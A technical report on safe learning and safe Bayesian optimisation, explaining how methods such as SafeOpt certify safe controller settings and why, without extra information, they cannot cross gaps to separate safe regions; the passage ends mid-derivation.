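# Why safe learning methods stop at local optima, and what global safe optimisation would require

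## What it means to learn without failures

Safe learning, also known as safe exploration, is the study in machine learning and control theory of how to improve a policy by trial and error when a bad trial does real harm. A policy is a rule that turns observations into actions, such as the controller of a robot or the program of a device that stimulates a patient's spinal cord. The learner is a program that repeatedly changes the numbers that define the policy, runs the new policy on the real system and measures the outcome.

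Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, observe that nearly all theory of sequential decision-making assumes that a learner can recover from any error. This assumption fails where one trial can wreck a machine or injure a patient. Some methods avoid failures during learning, and engineers have run them on real robots. These methods usually start from a policy already known to be safe, work outwards from it, and end at the best policy they can reach that way, which may be much worse than the best safe policy overall.

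### The problem

Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, put the problem in a form that later work on robot tuning took over. Write a for the policy parameter, the list of numbers that fixes the policy. The objective f(a) is how well policy a performs, and the safety value g(a) is positive or zero when the policy is safe. The task is to

maximise f(a) subject to g(a) ≥ 0.

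A failure is a trial of a policy a whose safety value g(a) is below zero. A problem may have several safety values, all of which must stay at or above zero, but one is enough to show the difficulty.

The learner knows neither f nor g. To find out anything about f(a) or g(a), it has to run a trial with a, which returns noisy measurements of both values. If it knew g, it could exclude the unsafe policies and search among the rest. Instead, it has to satisfy the constraint even in the trials it runs to find out which policies are safe.

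In *GoSafeOpt*, for example, Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues (2023) tuned the controller of a seven-joint robot arm that had to follow a set path past a wall. The controller pulls the arm's hand towards the path roughly as a set of damped springs would. Its parameters, *a*, are three numbers, one for the stiffness in each direction of space. Each ranges from 0 to 1.2, where 1 is the manufacturer's setting. The objective rewards staying close to the path. The safety value is the hand's smallest distance from the wall during the trial, minus a required margin, so a trial fails if the hand comes closer than that margin even once. Learning began at (0.6, 0.6, 0.6), and each run had 50 trials.

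Performance and safety can be the same quantity. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) requires the objective itself to stay above a threshold, which suits a medical case where the patient's response must be both improved and protected. Berkenkamp and colleagues separate the two because a robot controller with high gains can track its path closely on average and still overshoot.

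### Three demands that go by the name of safety

Researchers use the word "safe" for quite different guarantees. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) list seven common ways of formulating a safety constraint in reinforcement learning (learning from rewards how to act over many steps). Distinguishing three broad demands is enough here.

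The weakest requirement is that the final policy be safe, with failures allowed during the search. Constrained Bayesian optimisation takes this approach. It builds a statistical model of the unknown functions and uses it to choose each trial, aiming for a final policy that meets the constraint. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) distinguish this from safe optimisation, where a violation during the search is itself the harm. Sukhija and colleagues compared their safe method, GoSafeOpt, with a constrained one, EIC, on a simulated path-following task, over 20 runs of 200 trials. The two methods performed about equally well in the end, but EIC made more than fifteen unsafe trials on average and GoSafeOpt made none.

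Another demand puts a limit on average cost. Its usual setting is the constrained Markov decision process, in which a policy collects rewards and costs over the steps of an episode and the expected total cost must stay below a limit. Single episodes can still exceed that limit. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) has a small example in which an agent may repeat an action that brings one unit of reward and one unit of damage each time, or stop. If total damage must never exceed 5, the best policy repeats the action five times and stops. If only expected damage is limited to 5, the best policy in the example repeats the action with probability 5/6 at every step. It does no damage in one episode out of six, and more than twice the limit in about 13% of episodes.

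If the cost counts unsafe steps, a low enough average does bound the risk in a single episode, because the probability of at least one unsafe step cannot exceed the expected number of them. Wachi and colleagues use this inequality to relate the formulations. A limit of 0.01 thus keeps the chance of failure in one episode to 1% or less. Over 50 independent episodes, however, a 1% chance in each gives a roughly 40% chance of at least one failure. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* that many algorithms for constrained Markov decision processes meet their limit only once they have converged, and may break it while they learn.

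From here on, this report focuses mainly on the strictest demand, that with probability at least 1 − δ, no trial in the entire run is a failure. An engineer who sets the failure probability δ to 0.05 accepts at most a 5% chance that the run contains any failure, however long it lasts.

How much protection this gives still depends on what g measures. Vignola and colleagues require every policy they try, from the first episode on, to keep its expected cost within the limit. This fits the strict form, with g(a) as the limit minus the expected cost, but an unlucky episode can still exceed the limit. In the arm task, g is the closest approach to the wall. Sukhija and colleagues model the arm as deterministic, so a policy that is safe from a given starting position is safe from there every time.

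### What the learner must have beforehand

No method can meet the strict demand without prior knowledge. Liaw and Plaut cite the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one of two actions brings unlimited gain, the other brings unlimited loss, and the agent can only guess which is which. Sui and colleagues call the general task "hopeless" without assumptions, because the learner would not know where to begin. Two kinds of assumption allow the learner to start.

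One requirement is a safe seed, S0, which is a set of policies (perhaps only one) known to be safe before learning begins. It can come from a simulator or an engineer's experience, and it may perform badly. For a mobile robot, Sukhija and colleagues suggest a policy that barely moves it. Current methods still need a safe seed. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) assumes a non-empty one outright, while Vignola and colleagues assume a prior model good enough to show that at least one policy is safe under every version of the system the model allows. The learner must also be able to learn something from the seed. The agent that Liaw and Plaut study can always abstain at no risk, but when it abstains, it doesn't learn what would have happened if it had acted.

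The other assumption is regularity: similar policies have similar outcomes. Without it a trial of one policy would say nothing about its neighbours, and the learner could never leave the seed. The simplest version uses a Lipschitz constant L, an upper limit on how fast a function can change per unit of distance:

|g(a) − g(a′)| ≤ L‖a − a′‖.

Suppose the arm clears its margin by 6 cm at the starting setting and L is 30 cm per unit of stiffness. The safety value cannot reach zero less than 0.2 units from the start, so every setting within that distance is known to be safe before anyone tries it.

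Real measurements carry noise, and the learner needs to combine many of them. Most methods of this family do so with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate and an uncertainty for an unknown function at every point. It treats the function's values at any finite set of policies as jointly normally distributed. A kernel k(a, a′) states how closely the model expects the values at a and a′ to go together, and for common kernels it shrinks as the two policies move apart. If the model starts from a mean of zero, then after n measurements, collected in the list y_n, its mean and variance at a policy a are

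μ_n(a) = k_n(a) (K_n + σ²I)⁻¹ y_n

σ_n²(a) = k(a, a) − k_n(a) (K_n + σ²I)⁻¹ k_n(a)ᵀ.

Here k_n(a) is the row of kernel values between a and the policies tried so far, K_n is the table of kernel values among those policies, σ² is the noise variance and I is the identity matrix. The mean is a weighted sum of the measurements, with most of the weight on policies similar to a. The variance starts at k(a, a) and falls with every measurement that gives information about a.

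From these two numbers the learner forms a confidence interval,

μ_n(a) ± β^(1/2) σ_n(a),

where β sets how wide the interval is. The lower end matters for safety: if it lies above zero, the learner can count the policy as safe. Take a kernel with k(a, a) = 1, a noise variance of 0.01, β^(1/2) = 2, and a single measurement of 1. For a policy whose kernel value with the tried one is 0.9, the mean is 0.89 and the standard deviation 0.445, which puts the lower end almost exactly at zero. For a policy with a kernel value of 0.1, the mean is 0.10, the standard deviation nearly 1, and the lower end about −1.9. The trial has made the first policy just acceptable and has said next to nothing about the other.

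The multiplier β^(1/2) cannot be a matter of taste, because the interval has to contain the true value for every policy and every trial at once. Berkenkamp and colleagues use a result under which this holds with probability at least 1 − δ if

β^(1/2) = B + 4σ√(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)).

γ is the most information that the measurements taken so far could have carried about the function, and B is an upper bound on the function's RKHS norm.

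Every kernel defines a set of functions called its reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). The set contains all weighted sums of copies of the kernel centred at different policies, together with the limits of such sums. For a finite sum with weights α_i at the policies a_i, the squared norm is the sum of α_i α_j k(a_i, a_j) over all pairs. A function that changes sharply between similar policies needs large weights of opposite sign, and so has a large norm. Suppose that g is +1 at one policy and −1 at another, with k(a, a) = 1 as before. The smallest norm g can have is about 1.4 if the kernel value between the two policies is 0, and about 4.5 if it is 0.9. Assuming that the norm is at most B = 3 therefore rules out this change between the similar policies but allows it between the dissimilar ones. B limits how much g can change over a given distance as measured by the kernel, just as L does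 for ordinary distance.

The guarantee treats g as a fixed function, and its δ covers only randomness in the measurement noise. If the true norm exceeds B, the stated probability no longer applies. *PACSBO* (2024) notes that too high a bound makes the learner overcautious, while too low a bound may let unsafe trials through. According to *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), there is currently no way to derive a bound from ordinary engineering knowledge. Many implementations simply fix the multiplier. When Fiedler and colleagues did this with a multiplier of 2 on a test function, 2,862 of 10,000 runs contained a failure.

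Fiedler and colleagues prefer to base safety on a Lipschitz constant L, which an engineer can at least interpret as a limit on a rate of change. Estimating L from data doesn't solve the problem, because the trials needed for the estimate would already have to be safe. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) objects that L is as unknown as B and about as hard to estimate. That seems right about estimation, but L is easier to defend than B where physics limits the rate of change.

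### Two meanings of "local optimum"

Sukhija and colleagues write that most safe methods without a model of the system are "limited to local optima", meaning that these methods explore only the safe policies connected to the seed. Berkenkamp and colleagues also write that gradient methods converge to local optima, but they mean that the search stops where no small step gives an improvement. The two conditions can occur together, but they have different causes.

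Sukhija and colleagues describe a limit on the information a learner can gather. A learner that tries only policies it can show to be safe gets data only from those policies, and so, as *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) puts it, can hope to find the best policy only within a subset of the domain. This is the stated goal of SafeOpt, the algorithm that Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015. The search is global within that subset, and the result is local only in that it depends on the seed. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) warns that with a poor seed and cautious settings, the learner may never get beyond the region where it began.

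A stationary point, on the other hand, is a policy that no small permitted change improves to first order. It is a limit of the optimiser, which may stop there even when the learner could already show that a better policy is safe. Berkenkamp and colleagues give a one-dimensional example in which their method reaches the best safe policy within ten trials. They note that a gradient method would have stayed at the starting point. Methods that treat safe learning as an optimisation problem and keep every step within the constraints can run into both limits because, as *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) notes, they often don't actively gather information.

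A controller with a single stiffness setting might be safe from 0 to 0.5 and from 0.8 to 1.2, and fail in between. Suppose its performance peaks at 0.1, 0.4 and 1.0, and each peak is higher than the last. A learner that starts at 0.05 and follows the slope stops at 0.1. Restarting from other settings that it can show to be safe, or searching all of them, would take it to 0.4 but not to 1.0. To reach 1.0, the learner needs information about settings beyond 0.5, which could come from an outside source, a trial that a backup policy can cut short, or a trial that is allowed to fail.

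## How the set of policies known to be safe grows, and where it stops

Sui and colleagues' SafeOpt algorithm shows clearly why a safe learner stays near its seed, because each of its steps is explicit and a theorem states where it ends up. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* calls it arguably the most popular algorithm of its kind. The description below follows Berkenkamp and colleagues' version, which keeps f and g separate.

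### One round of SafeOpt

SafeOpt works on a finite list of candidate policies, such as a fine grid of controller settings. For each policy, it keeps one confidence interval for f and another for g.

A round begins with an update of these intervals. The Gaussian process, fitted to all measurements so far, supplies a new interval for each policy, and the learner keeps only the part that overlaps with the old one:

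C_n(a) = C_{n−1}(a) ∩ [μ_{n−1}(a) ± β_n^(1/2) σ_{n−1}(a)].

The first interval for g is [0, ∞) at the seed policies and the whole real line everywhere else. Because of the overlap rule, the interval's lower end, l_n(a), never falls and its upper end, u_n(a), never rises. Without this rule, an interval could widen as β_n grows with more measurements, and a policy already shown to be safe could lose that status.

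The learner then works out the certified set S_n, the policies it can show to be safe. By the Lipschitz condition, every policy within a distance l_n(a)/L of a certified policy a is also safe. So

S_n = {a′ : l_n(a) − L‖a − a′‖ ≥ 0 for some a in S_{n−1}}.

Only policies in S_n may be tried, and trying most of those would be a waste. SafeOpt narrows the choice to two groups. The potential maximisers are the certified policies that could still turn out to be the best: the upper end of their interval for f is at least as high as the highest lower end of any certified policy. If the learner knows that one policy performs above 0.55, it can drop another that certainly performs below 0.45. The expanders are the certified policies from which S_n might grow. A policy a is an expander if some a′ outside S_n satisfies

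u_n(a) − L‖a − a′‖ ≥ 0,

which means that a would certify a′ if its safety value turned out to be as high as the interval allows. An expander may perform terribly. It earns its trial by what it could reveal about its neighbours.

The learner tries the policy in these two groups with the widest interval for either f or g. Early on, this is usually a policy at the edge of the certified set, where uncertainty is highest. The set grows in bursts, staying the same for several trials while measurements narrow the intervals, then adding new policies, which may include new maximisers and expanders.

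The loop has no built-in end, but Sui and colleagues' analysis gives a stopping rule. Once no potential maximiser or expander has an interval wider than ε, the learner can stop and return the certified policy with the highest lower bound on f.

To see what the expanders contribute, Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a simpler rule, Safe-UCB, which always tries the certified policy with the highest upper bound on performance. They ran both on 100 random functions, from 100 safe starting points each, for 100 trials. Safe-UCB did worse on average because it sometimes passed over low-performing policies at the edge of the certified set and got stuck at a local optimum. SafeOpt certifies policies in exactly the same way but got past this limit, which came from Safe-UCB's rule for choosing which policy to try.

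### The reachable set and what the theorem promises

How far can this process go? Noise keeps the learner from ever knowing g exactly, but enough trials of a policy bring the estimate to within ε. Sui and colleagues therefore ask which policies a learner could certify if it knew g to within ε everywhere in some set S. Their answer is the one-step reachability operator:

R_ε(S) = S ∪ {a : g(a′) − ε − L‖a − a′‖ ≥ 0 for some a′ in S}.

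Applying the one-step reachability operator to the seed S0 gives the policies that the learner can certify as safe from S0. Once the learner has tried those, a second application gives the policies that the learner can certify from them. Repeating this until no new policies are added gives the reachable set, R̄_ε(S0). The true g, the seed, L and ε determine this set before the first trial, whereas S_n also depends on the measurements the learner happens to get.

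Write f*_ε for the best performance of any policy in the reachable set. Suppose that L and the norm bound B are valid and the seed policies really are safe. The theorem then says that with probability at least 1 − δ, two things hold together:

- no trial is ever a failure;
- from trial n* onwards, the policy that SafeOpt would return performs at least as well as f*_ε − ε.

The number n* is the smallest that satisfies

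n* / (β_{n*} γ_{n*}) ≥ 8(|R̄_0(S0)| + 1) / (ε² ln(1 + σ⁻²)),

where |R̄_0(S0)| counts the policies that would be reachable with perfect measurements.

As long as the confidence intervals contain the true values, every policy in the certified set S_n is safe. While this set stays the same, the learner keeps trying the candidate with the widest interval, so the widest interval must shrink. Once every expander's interval is narrower than ε, either the next trial adds a policy to the set, or the set already contains everything in R̄_ε(S0). When the potential maximisers' intervals are also narrower than ε, the learner has found a policy within ε of the best one in the set.

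The theorem's guarantee is relative to the best policy in the reachable set, not to the global safe optimum.

### A worked example with two safe regions

Take policies a between 0 and 10, with the safety value

g(a) = 1 − |a − 2| for a ≤ 4, and g(a) = 2 − |a − 7| for a > 4.

The safe regions are [1, 3] and [5, 9]. The seed is the single policy a = 2, which has a performance of 0.4. The best performance in the left region is 0.6, at a = 2.5, and the best overall is 1.0, at a = 7. The engineer assumes L = 2, which is valid because g never changes by more than 1 per unit. The measurement accuracy ε is 0.1.

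At the seed, g is 1, of which the learner can use 0.9. Allowing for a loss of 2 per unit of distance, it can extend the certified set by 0.45, which moves the right edge to 2.45. There g is 0.55 and the usable part is 0.45, so the edge moves another 0.225, to 2.675. The next two steps bring it to 2.79 and 2.84. Each step covers half the remaining distance to 2.9, where g equals ε and nothing usable is left. The left edge approaches 1.1 in the same way.

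The second step adds the policy at 2.5 to the safe set. The theorem therefore guarantees a result of at least 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, and the learner will probably do a little better. More trials can make ε smaller, which moves the right-hand limit from 2.9 towards 3 but not past it, so the learner still can't reach the policy at 7.

The theorem requires far too many trials to be practical, even in this small problem. With candidates spaced 0.01 apart and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the right-hand side of the condition is about 35,000. With a kernel for which k(a, a) = 1, B must be at least 2 because g reaches 2, which puts n* well over 300,000. The bound covers the worst case and grows with the number of candidates on the grid. Experiments use far fewer trials. Berkenkamp and colleagues tuned two gains of a quadrotor's position controller in 30 flights, none of which broke the constraint.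 But they fixed the multiplier β^(1/2) at 2, so the theorem did not strictly cover those flights.

### Why certification cannot jump

In the example, the certified set gradually grows to the edge of its region and stops. There is a short argument that even a policy with a large safety margin cannot certify a policy on the far side of a gap in a single step.

Suppose a′ certifies a, so that g(a′) − ε ≥ L‖a − a′‖. Take any policy b on the straight line between them. It is no further from a′ than a is, so

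g(a′) − ε − L‖b − a′‖ ≥ g(a′) − ε − L‖a − a′‖ ≥ 0,

and a′ certifies b too. A policy therefore never certifies another without certifying the whole segment between them. If L is valid, everything on that segment really is safe. It follows that a chain of such segments, all made up of safe policies, leads from any reachable policy back to the seed. The reachable set lies entirely inside the safe regions that contain a seed policy, however small ε is and however long the learner runs.

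To certify the policy at 5 directly from the seed at 2, the learner would need a safety value of at least 6.1 at 2. The actual value is 1, and it has to be small because, if L is valid, g can never exceed L times the distance to the nearest unsafe policy. A second seed would help. If the engineer also knew that a = 6 was safe, the same process would spread from there to cover the policies between 5.1 and 8.9, including the optimum at 7.

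The argument requires every policy on the segment to be a candidate. If a parameter can take only widely spaced values, a step can pass over the gap between them, though a valid L still guarantees that the policy it lands on is safe. The argument also assumes a single safety value. Berkenkamp and colleagues allow several, and in their version one certified policy may be used to show that a new policy meets the first constraint, while another is used for the second. With two or more parameters, the new policy could then, in principle, lie on a separate safe island. This is not a practical way to find such islands, since nothing steers the learner towards them.

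Some recent methods measure distance through the kernel. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* replaces L‖a − a′‖ with B d_k(a, a′), where

d_k(a, a′) = √(2(k(a, a) − k(a, a′))).

The reachability operator and the type of guarantee are otherwise the same. If the kernel depends only on distance and decreases as distance grows, the policies within a given kernel distance of a′ still form a ball around it, and the segment argument still holds. The length of a step also has a fixed limit. With k(a, a) = 1, g can't exceed B, so no policy can certify another whose kernel value with it is below one half.

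### When the Gaussian process is the certificate

In practice, many implementations don't use L to certify anything, because a suitable value is hard to specify. For their flights, Berkenkamp and colleagues used the model's own lower bound:

S_n = S0 ∪ {a : l_n(a) ≥ 0}, with l_n(a) = μ_{n−1}(a) − β_n^(1/2) σ_{n−1}(a).

The safety guarantee still holds after this change, because it requires only that the confidence intervals be correct. The guarantee of full exploration is harder to keep. How far a Gaussian process generalises depends on the particular noisy measurements it has received, so it is no longer easy to specify in advance which policies the learner will eventually certify. Sui and colleagues get around this by counting a policy as safe if it passes either the Lipschitz test or the model's own test. A version of their theorem still holds, but with a worse bound on the number of trials.

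In *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes*, Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2022) make a weaker claim about their method: if the certified set stops growing, the uncertainty inside it eventually vanishes. Their 2024 paper, *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization*, defines reachability to match the new certificate. R_ε(S) is the set of policies that would be certified under every Gaussian process that meets three conditions: it could result from some set of measurements, its intervals contain the true g, and its uncertainty on the set S is at most ε. Applying R_ε repeatedly from the seed gives a reachable set as before, and they prove that their method certifies all of it when the list of policies is finite.

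The segment argument, however, does not carry over, because the learner now checks the candidate's own interval, and the formula allows this interval to lie above zero on the far side of a gap. With the usual kernels, this rarely happens. In the earlier example of a single measurement, the lower end of the interval only just reached zero at a policy whose kernel value with the tried one was 0.9. For the common squared-exponential kernel, exp(−d²/2ℓ²), that value corresponds to a distance d of only 0.46ℓ, where the length scale ℓ is the distance over which the function is expected to change appreciably.

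Several trials can do more than a single trial because the model can extrapolate a trend from them. At the edge of a safe region, however, g trends downwards. The squared-exponential kernel assumes functions so smooth that, in principle, exact values on one small interval would determine them everywhere. This helps little with noisy measurements, because small errors grow quickly as the model extrapolates.

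An engineer can also build knowledge into the kernel that justifies a jump across unsafe settings. For example, a controller might damp a 200 Hz vibration by playing it back after a delay. Adding 5 milliseconds to the delay shifts the signal by one full period, which leaves a steady vibration unchanged, so the engineer could choose a kernel that treats the two delays as near neighbours. Trials at the first delay might then certify the second as safe, even if delays around halfway between them are unsafe.

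### Better choices of trial

Much of the work since 2015 has gone into better rules for choosing which policy from the certified set to try next. These rules can make the set grow faster, but they do not change what a measurement can certify.

*Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) introduces StageOpt, which splits the run into two stages. In the first, the learner tries only expanders, always choosing the most uncertain one. In the second, it searches the certified set for the best performance with an ordinary optimisation rule. This suits problems where safety and performance have very different scales, or where a physician would rather begin by asking only whether a stimulus is comfortable. StageOpt did better than SafeOpt in the paper's simulations. But it still seeks the best policy under the same operator R_ε, and the paper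 states that it may miss the global optimum if the safe region around that optimum is "topologically separate" from that of the seed.

Bottero and colleagues' approach, information-theoretic safe exploration, asks directly which trial would reveal most about the safety of some other policy. For a policy z, let H_n(z) be the entropy of the question "is z safe?" under the current model. It is largest when the answer is a coin toss and zero when the answer is certain. The value of trying a certified policy a is the expected drop in this entropy,

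I_n(a, z) = H_n(z) − E[H_{n+1}(z) after a trial of a],

and the learner picks the certified a, together with any z at all, for which the drop is largest. No Lipschitz constant is needed. The 2024 version compares this value with the expected information about the best performance in the reachable set, and makes the trial that scores higher on either count.

Bottero and colleagues tested their method on a problem where the safe optimum lies beyond a long passage of policies that are only just safe. They report that it first learned about a lower peak on the near side, then got through the passage. SafeOpt was slow to get through unless its Lipschitz constant was well chosen. In four and six dimensions, with noise that differed between two halves of the domain, the older methods stayed in a smaller neighbourhood of the start throughout the runs. A learner with a limited number of trials can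 therefore end up with a poor policy well before it has explored every policy it could safely reach, and a better rule for choosing what to try next fixes this.

The same paper also shows that no such rule has taken safe methods past the reachable optimum. On 50 pairs of random functions, Bottero and colleagues compared the safe methods with an optimiser that ignored the constraint. That optimiser found policies better than the reachable optimum, which the safe methods could only approach, but it violated the constraint hundreds of times as often as they did.

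### Evidence that safe regions come in pieces

None of this would matter much if the safe policies always formed a single region. For linear controllers, where failure can mean that the system becomes unstable, control theorists have studied the question in detail, and simple cases already break apart. Take a system with one feedback gain k whose behaviour depends on the roots of

s³ + (1 + k)s² + (1 + k)s + (5k − 1).

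By the standard Routh–Hurwitz test, the system is stable exactly when all these coefficients are positive and the product of the two middle ones exceeds the last. The first condition requires k > 0.2. The second requires (1 + k)² > 5k − 1, or (k − 1)(k − 2) > 0. The system is therefore stable for gains between 0.2 and 1 and for gains above 2. An engineer who starts at 0.5 and raises the gain in careful steps will lose stability at 1 and see no sign that it returns above 2.

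*On Topological Properties of the Set of Stabilizing Feedback Gains* (2019) shows that for a discrete-time system of order n with a single gain, the stabilising values of that gain form at most n/2 separate intervals, rounded up. With several gains, the stabilising set is connected if the controller sees the full state and every gain can be tuned freely, according to *On Topological and Metrical Properties of Stabilizing Feedback Gains* (2019). If the gains must follow a fixed pattern, the number of separate regions can grow exponentially with the number of state variables. Such patterns are common, for example when each joint of a robot responds only to its own sensor.

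A separate region need not contain anything better. *Analysis of the Optimization Landscape of Linear Quadratic Gaussian (LQG) Control* (2021) studies controllers that use noisy measurements and have an internal state the same size as the system's. The parameter settings that stabilise the system form at most two connected regions. When there are two, changing the coordinates of the controller's internal state maps one onto the other. This doesn't affect the controller's behaviour, so both regions contain the same controllers with different parameter values, and a learner confined to one region misses no better controller in the other. *Connectivity of the Feasible and Sublevel Sets of Dynamic Output Feedback Control* (2022) extends the result to controllers that must also meet a robustness requirement. In its example, an unstable system has two regions and a stable variant has one.

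These results cover only stability. Safety can also require avoiding collisions and limiting temperatures and forces, and it is an open question how often these requirements split a real machine's safe policies into separate regions. The robot arm in the previous section is one physical example with a separate safe region, and it comes up again in the discussion of backup policies.

In *BOATS*, Dharmaputra, Reckinger and colleagues (2024) demonstrate the consequence for SafeOpt itself. They wanted to suppress thermoacoustic instability, the violent pressure pulsations that can build up when the flame and sound waves in a gas turbine's combustor interact. Before tuning a real combustor, they tried SafeOpt on an artificial problem with one parameter p, where lower values of the objective are better. With their first constraint, SafeOpt found the global optimum. They then altered the constraint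 and widened the range of p to [0, 16], so that the safe policies split into [0.5, 9] and [12.5, 15]. They constructed this gap rather than finding it in combustor data.

In Dharmaputra and colleagues' example, SafeOpt started in the left region, kept to the constraint and settled at the best point there. Their formula puts this point near p = 7.5, with an objective of about 101. The algorithm never reached the global optimum at p = 14, where the objective is about −156. Their version certifies policies by the Gaussian process's own bound, with a squared-exponential kernel, instead of using a Lipschitz constant, but it still did not cross the gap. They believe that the same could happen in a real experiment. As remedies, they mention starting with policies from every safe region or allowing the algorithm to try some unsafe policies along the way.

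## Why a better algorithm cannot cross the gap on the same information

SafeOpt, which tries only what its own rules certify, never reached the second safe region, either in the worked example or in Dharmaputra and colleagues' test. No learner, however clever, can reliably find that region from safe trials alone. The proof compares two versions of the problem that produce exactly the same data.

### Two worlds with the same data

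World 1 is the earlier example. The seed, at a = 2, lies in the safe region [1, 3], and the best policy, at a = 7, lies in the separate safe region [5, 9]. In world 2, the safety value is

g(a) = 1 − |a − 2|

for every a from 0 to 10. Only [1, 3] is safe there, and the policy at 7 has a safety value of −4. The objective f and the measurement noise are the same in both worlds. The safety values also agree up to a = 4, so a trial anywhere in [1, 3] gives measurements with the same distribution in both. The assumed Lipschitz constant, L = 2, is valid in both.

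Suppose a learner's failure probability is at most δ in both worlds. It may use any model, any amount of computing and random choices. If it runs in both worlds with the same random choices and the same noise, the two runs are identical until it leaves [1, 3], so it leaves in both worlds or in neither. Leaving is a failure in world 2, so it happens there with probability at most δ. The learner therefore leaves with the same probability in world 1, and since it must leave [1, 3] to reach the policy at 7, it reaches that policy with probability at most δ.

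More trials in [1, 3] don't help, because even a million measurements there have the same joint distribution in both worlds. A learner given the entire objective f, including the fact that the policy at 7 performs best, still couldn't determine whether that policy was safe.

The usual measure of what this costs is regret, the total performance lost over T trials compared with always using the global safe optimum a*:

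Regret_T = Σ_{t=1}^{T} [f(a*) − f(a_t)].

In world 1, f(a*) is 1.0 and no policy in the left region scores above 0.6. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner incurs regret of at least 0.4 in every trial. With δ = 0.05, its expected total regret over 1,000 trials is at least 380.

### Published versions of the limit

Sui and colleagues state the limit as a remark: no algorithm that can learn the unknown function only to within ε will ever establish that a policy outside the reachable set is safe. They call this easy to see and leave out the proof, but a more general form of world 2 supplies one. Define

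h(a) = max over a′ in R̄_ε(S0) of [g(a′) − ε − L‖a − a′‖].

The function h changes by at most L per unit of distance and equals g(a) − ε at every policy a in the reachable set. Outside that set h is negative, because the set already contains every policy where h is zero or more. A learner that can't distinguish g from g − ε therefore can't rule out h, under which every policy outside the reachable set is unsafe.

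The limit extends beyond methods that model safety as a function of the policy parameter. Vignola and colleagues, who instead learn a model of the system's dynamics, also note that the safe policies may form separate regions and that safe updates can identify only the reachable safe policies.

A formal impossibility result comes from Sridharan and Yoo (2024), in *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*. They assume that the true safety function belongs to a known class of functions. With their signs reversed to match g, the result concerns a set of policies P* and a number c* > 0 that meet three conditions:

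1. Every policy in P* is safe.
2. For every policy a outside P*, the class contains a function that equals the true g throughout P* and is negative at a.
3. The best policy in P* performs worse than the global safe optimum by at least c*.

Any learner that is guaranteed, with high probability, to stay safe in every round then has regret of at least c*T. In the example, P* is [1, 3] and c* is 0.4. Condition 2 means that even exact knowledge of g throughout P* would not show that any other policy is safe. In the proof, the learner starts with all of P* as its seed, which can only help it, but it still cannot safely try any policy outside P*.

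Read literally, condition 2 is slightly too weak for a guarantee that allows a failure probability δ. Suppose there are twenty policies outside P*, all safe and better than anything inside, and twenty alternative functions, each of which makes a different one of these policies unsafe. Condition 2 holds, but a learner that picks one of the twenty policies at random and keeps to it fails with probability only 1/20 under each alternative, and it may do far better than any policy in P*. The conclusion therefore doesn't follow for δ = 0.05. It does follow if a single alternative makes all the outside policies unsafe at once, as world 2 does in the example and h does for Lipschitz functions in general, except that the learner may still leave P* with probability up to δ.

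A learner can get stuck even without a gap. Sridharan and Yoo give an example in which policies are vectors, and a policy a is safe when its inner product with an unknown vector is zero or less. The safe policies form a connected half of the space, but the seed contains only a = 0. The inner product there is zero whatever the unknown vector is, so the learner learns nothing about that vector from trials at the seed. A step in a random direction would be unsafe half the time, so the learner may leave the seed with probability at most 2δ.

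Sridharan and Yoo also work out when a learner gets trapped in this way. Their algorithm tracks the set of actions that are safe under every function still consistent with the data, and a larger set of actions that are safe under at least one. An ordinary learning algorithm proposes an action from the larger set, and a mapping replaces it with one from the smaller set. The replacement may perform worse, but trying it may rule out some of the remaining functions. They define a quantity that weighs the lost performance against the information gained. If its long-run average stays above zero for every mapping, a set P* exists and regret must grow in proportion to T. They prove this for a fixed loss function, with some technical conditions on the class.

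### What the argument assumes

The two-world argument needs four premises, and each suggests a way out.

- **Trials are black boxes.** A trial returns measurements of f and g for the policy tried, and the learner can't interrupt it. If it could switch to a backup policy when things began to go wrong, a trial at 7 need not end in failure even in world 2.
- **All the data come from the seed's region.** A simulator or a similar machine might rule out world 2. It might also just make it unlikely. The guarantee has to hold in every world that the learner considers possible, but an engineer with good reason to put the chance of world 2 at 1% could try the policy at 7 with a 1% risk of failure.
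- **Failures are not allowed, except with probability δ.** A single trial at 7 would settle which world is the true one, because the two safety values there differ by 6. Sridharan and Yoo show that the obstacle disappears if the total violation only has to grow more slowly than the number of rounds.
- **The class of possible safety functions is too rich to extrapolate.** If the engineer knew that g was a straight line, its exact values at two policies in [1, 3] would determine it everywhere. For linear constraints and losses, with a ball of radius b around zero as the seed, Sridharan and Yoo give an algorithm whose regret grows only in proportion to √T/b, apart from logarithmic factors and the dimension.

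### Smooth functions and the third decimal place

The squared-exponential kernel, the most common choice, seems to break the last of these premises. Its RKHS contains only analytic functions, which equal their own Taylor series near every point, so exact values on one small interval would determine the whole function. The safety functions of worlds 1 and 2 have kinks, so neither belongs to this space, and no two different functions in it can agree on all of [1, 3]. With exact data from that interval, the learner could work out whether the policy at 7 was safe.

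Sui and colleagues note that every function on a finite list of policies has a finite norm under a kernel of this kind. So even if the safety function is analytic, any safety values on the left can occur with any values on the right, and only the norm bound B could exclude a combination.

But B doesn't exclude the dangerous ones. Suppose the true g lies in the RKHS, has nearly the shape of world 1, and equals 2 at a = 7. Take a length scale of 1 and define

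g₂(a) = g(a) − 3k(a, 7) = g(a) − 3 exp(−(a − 7)²/2).

Under g₂, the policy at 7 has a safety value of −1 and the whole right region is unsafe. The kernel's reproducing property, which says that the inner product of g with k(·, 7) is g(7), gives the norm:

‖g₂‖² = ‖g‖² − 6g(7) + 9 = ‖g‖² − 3.

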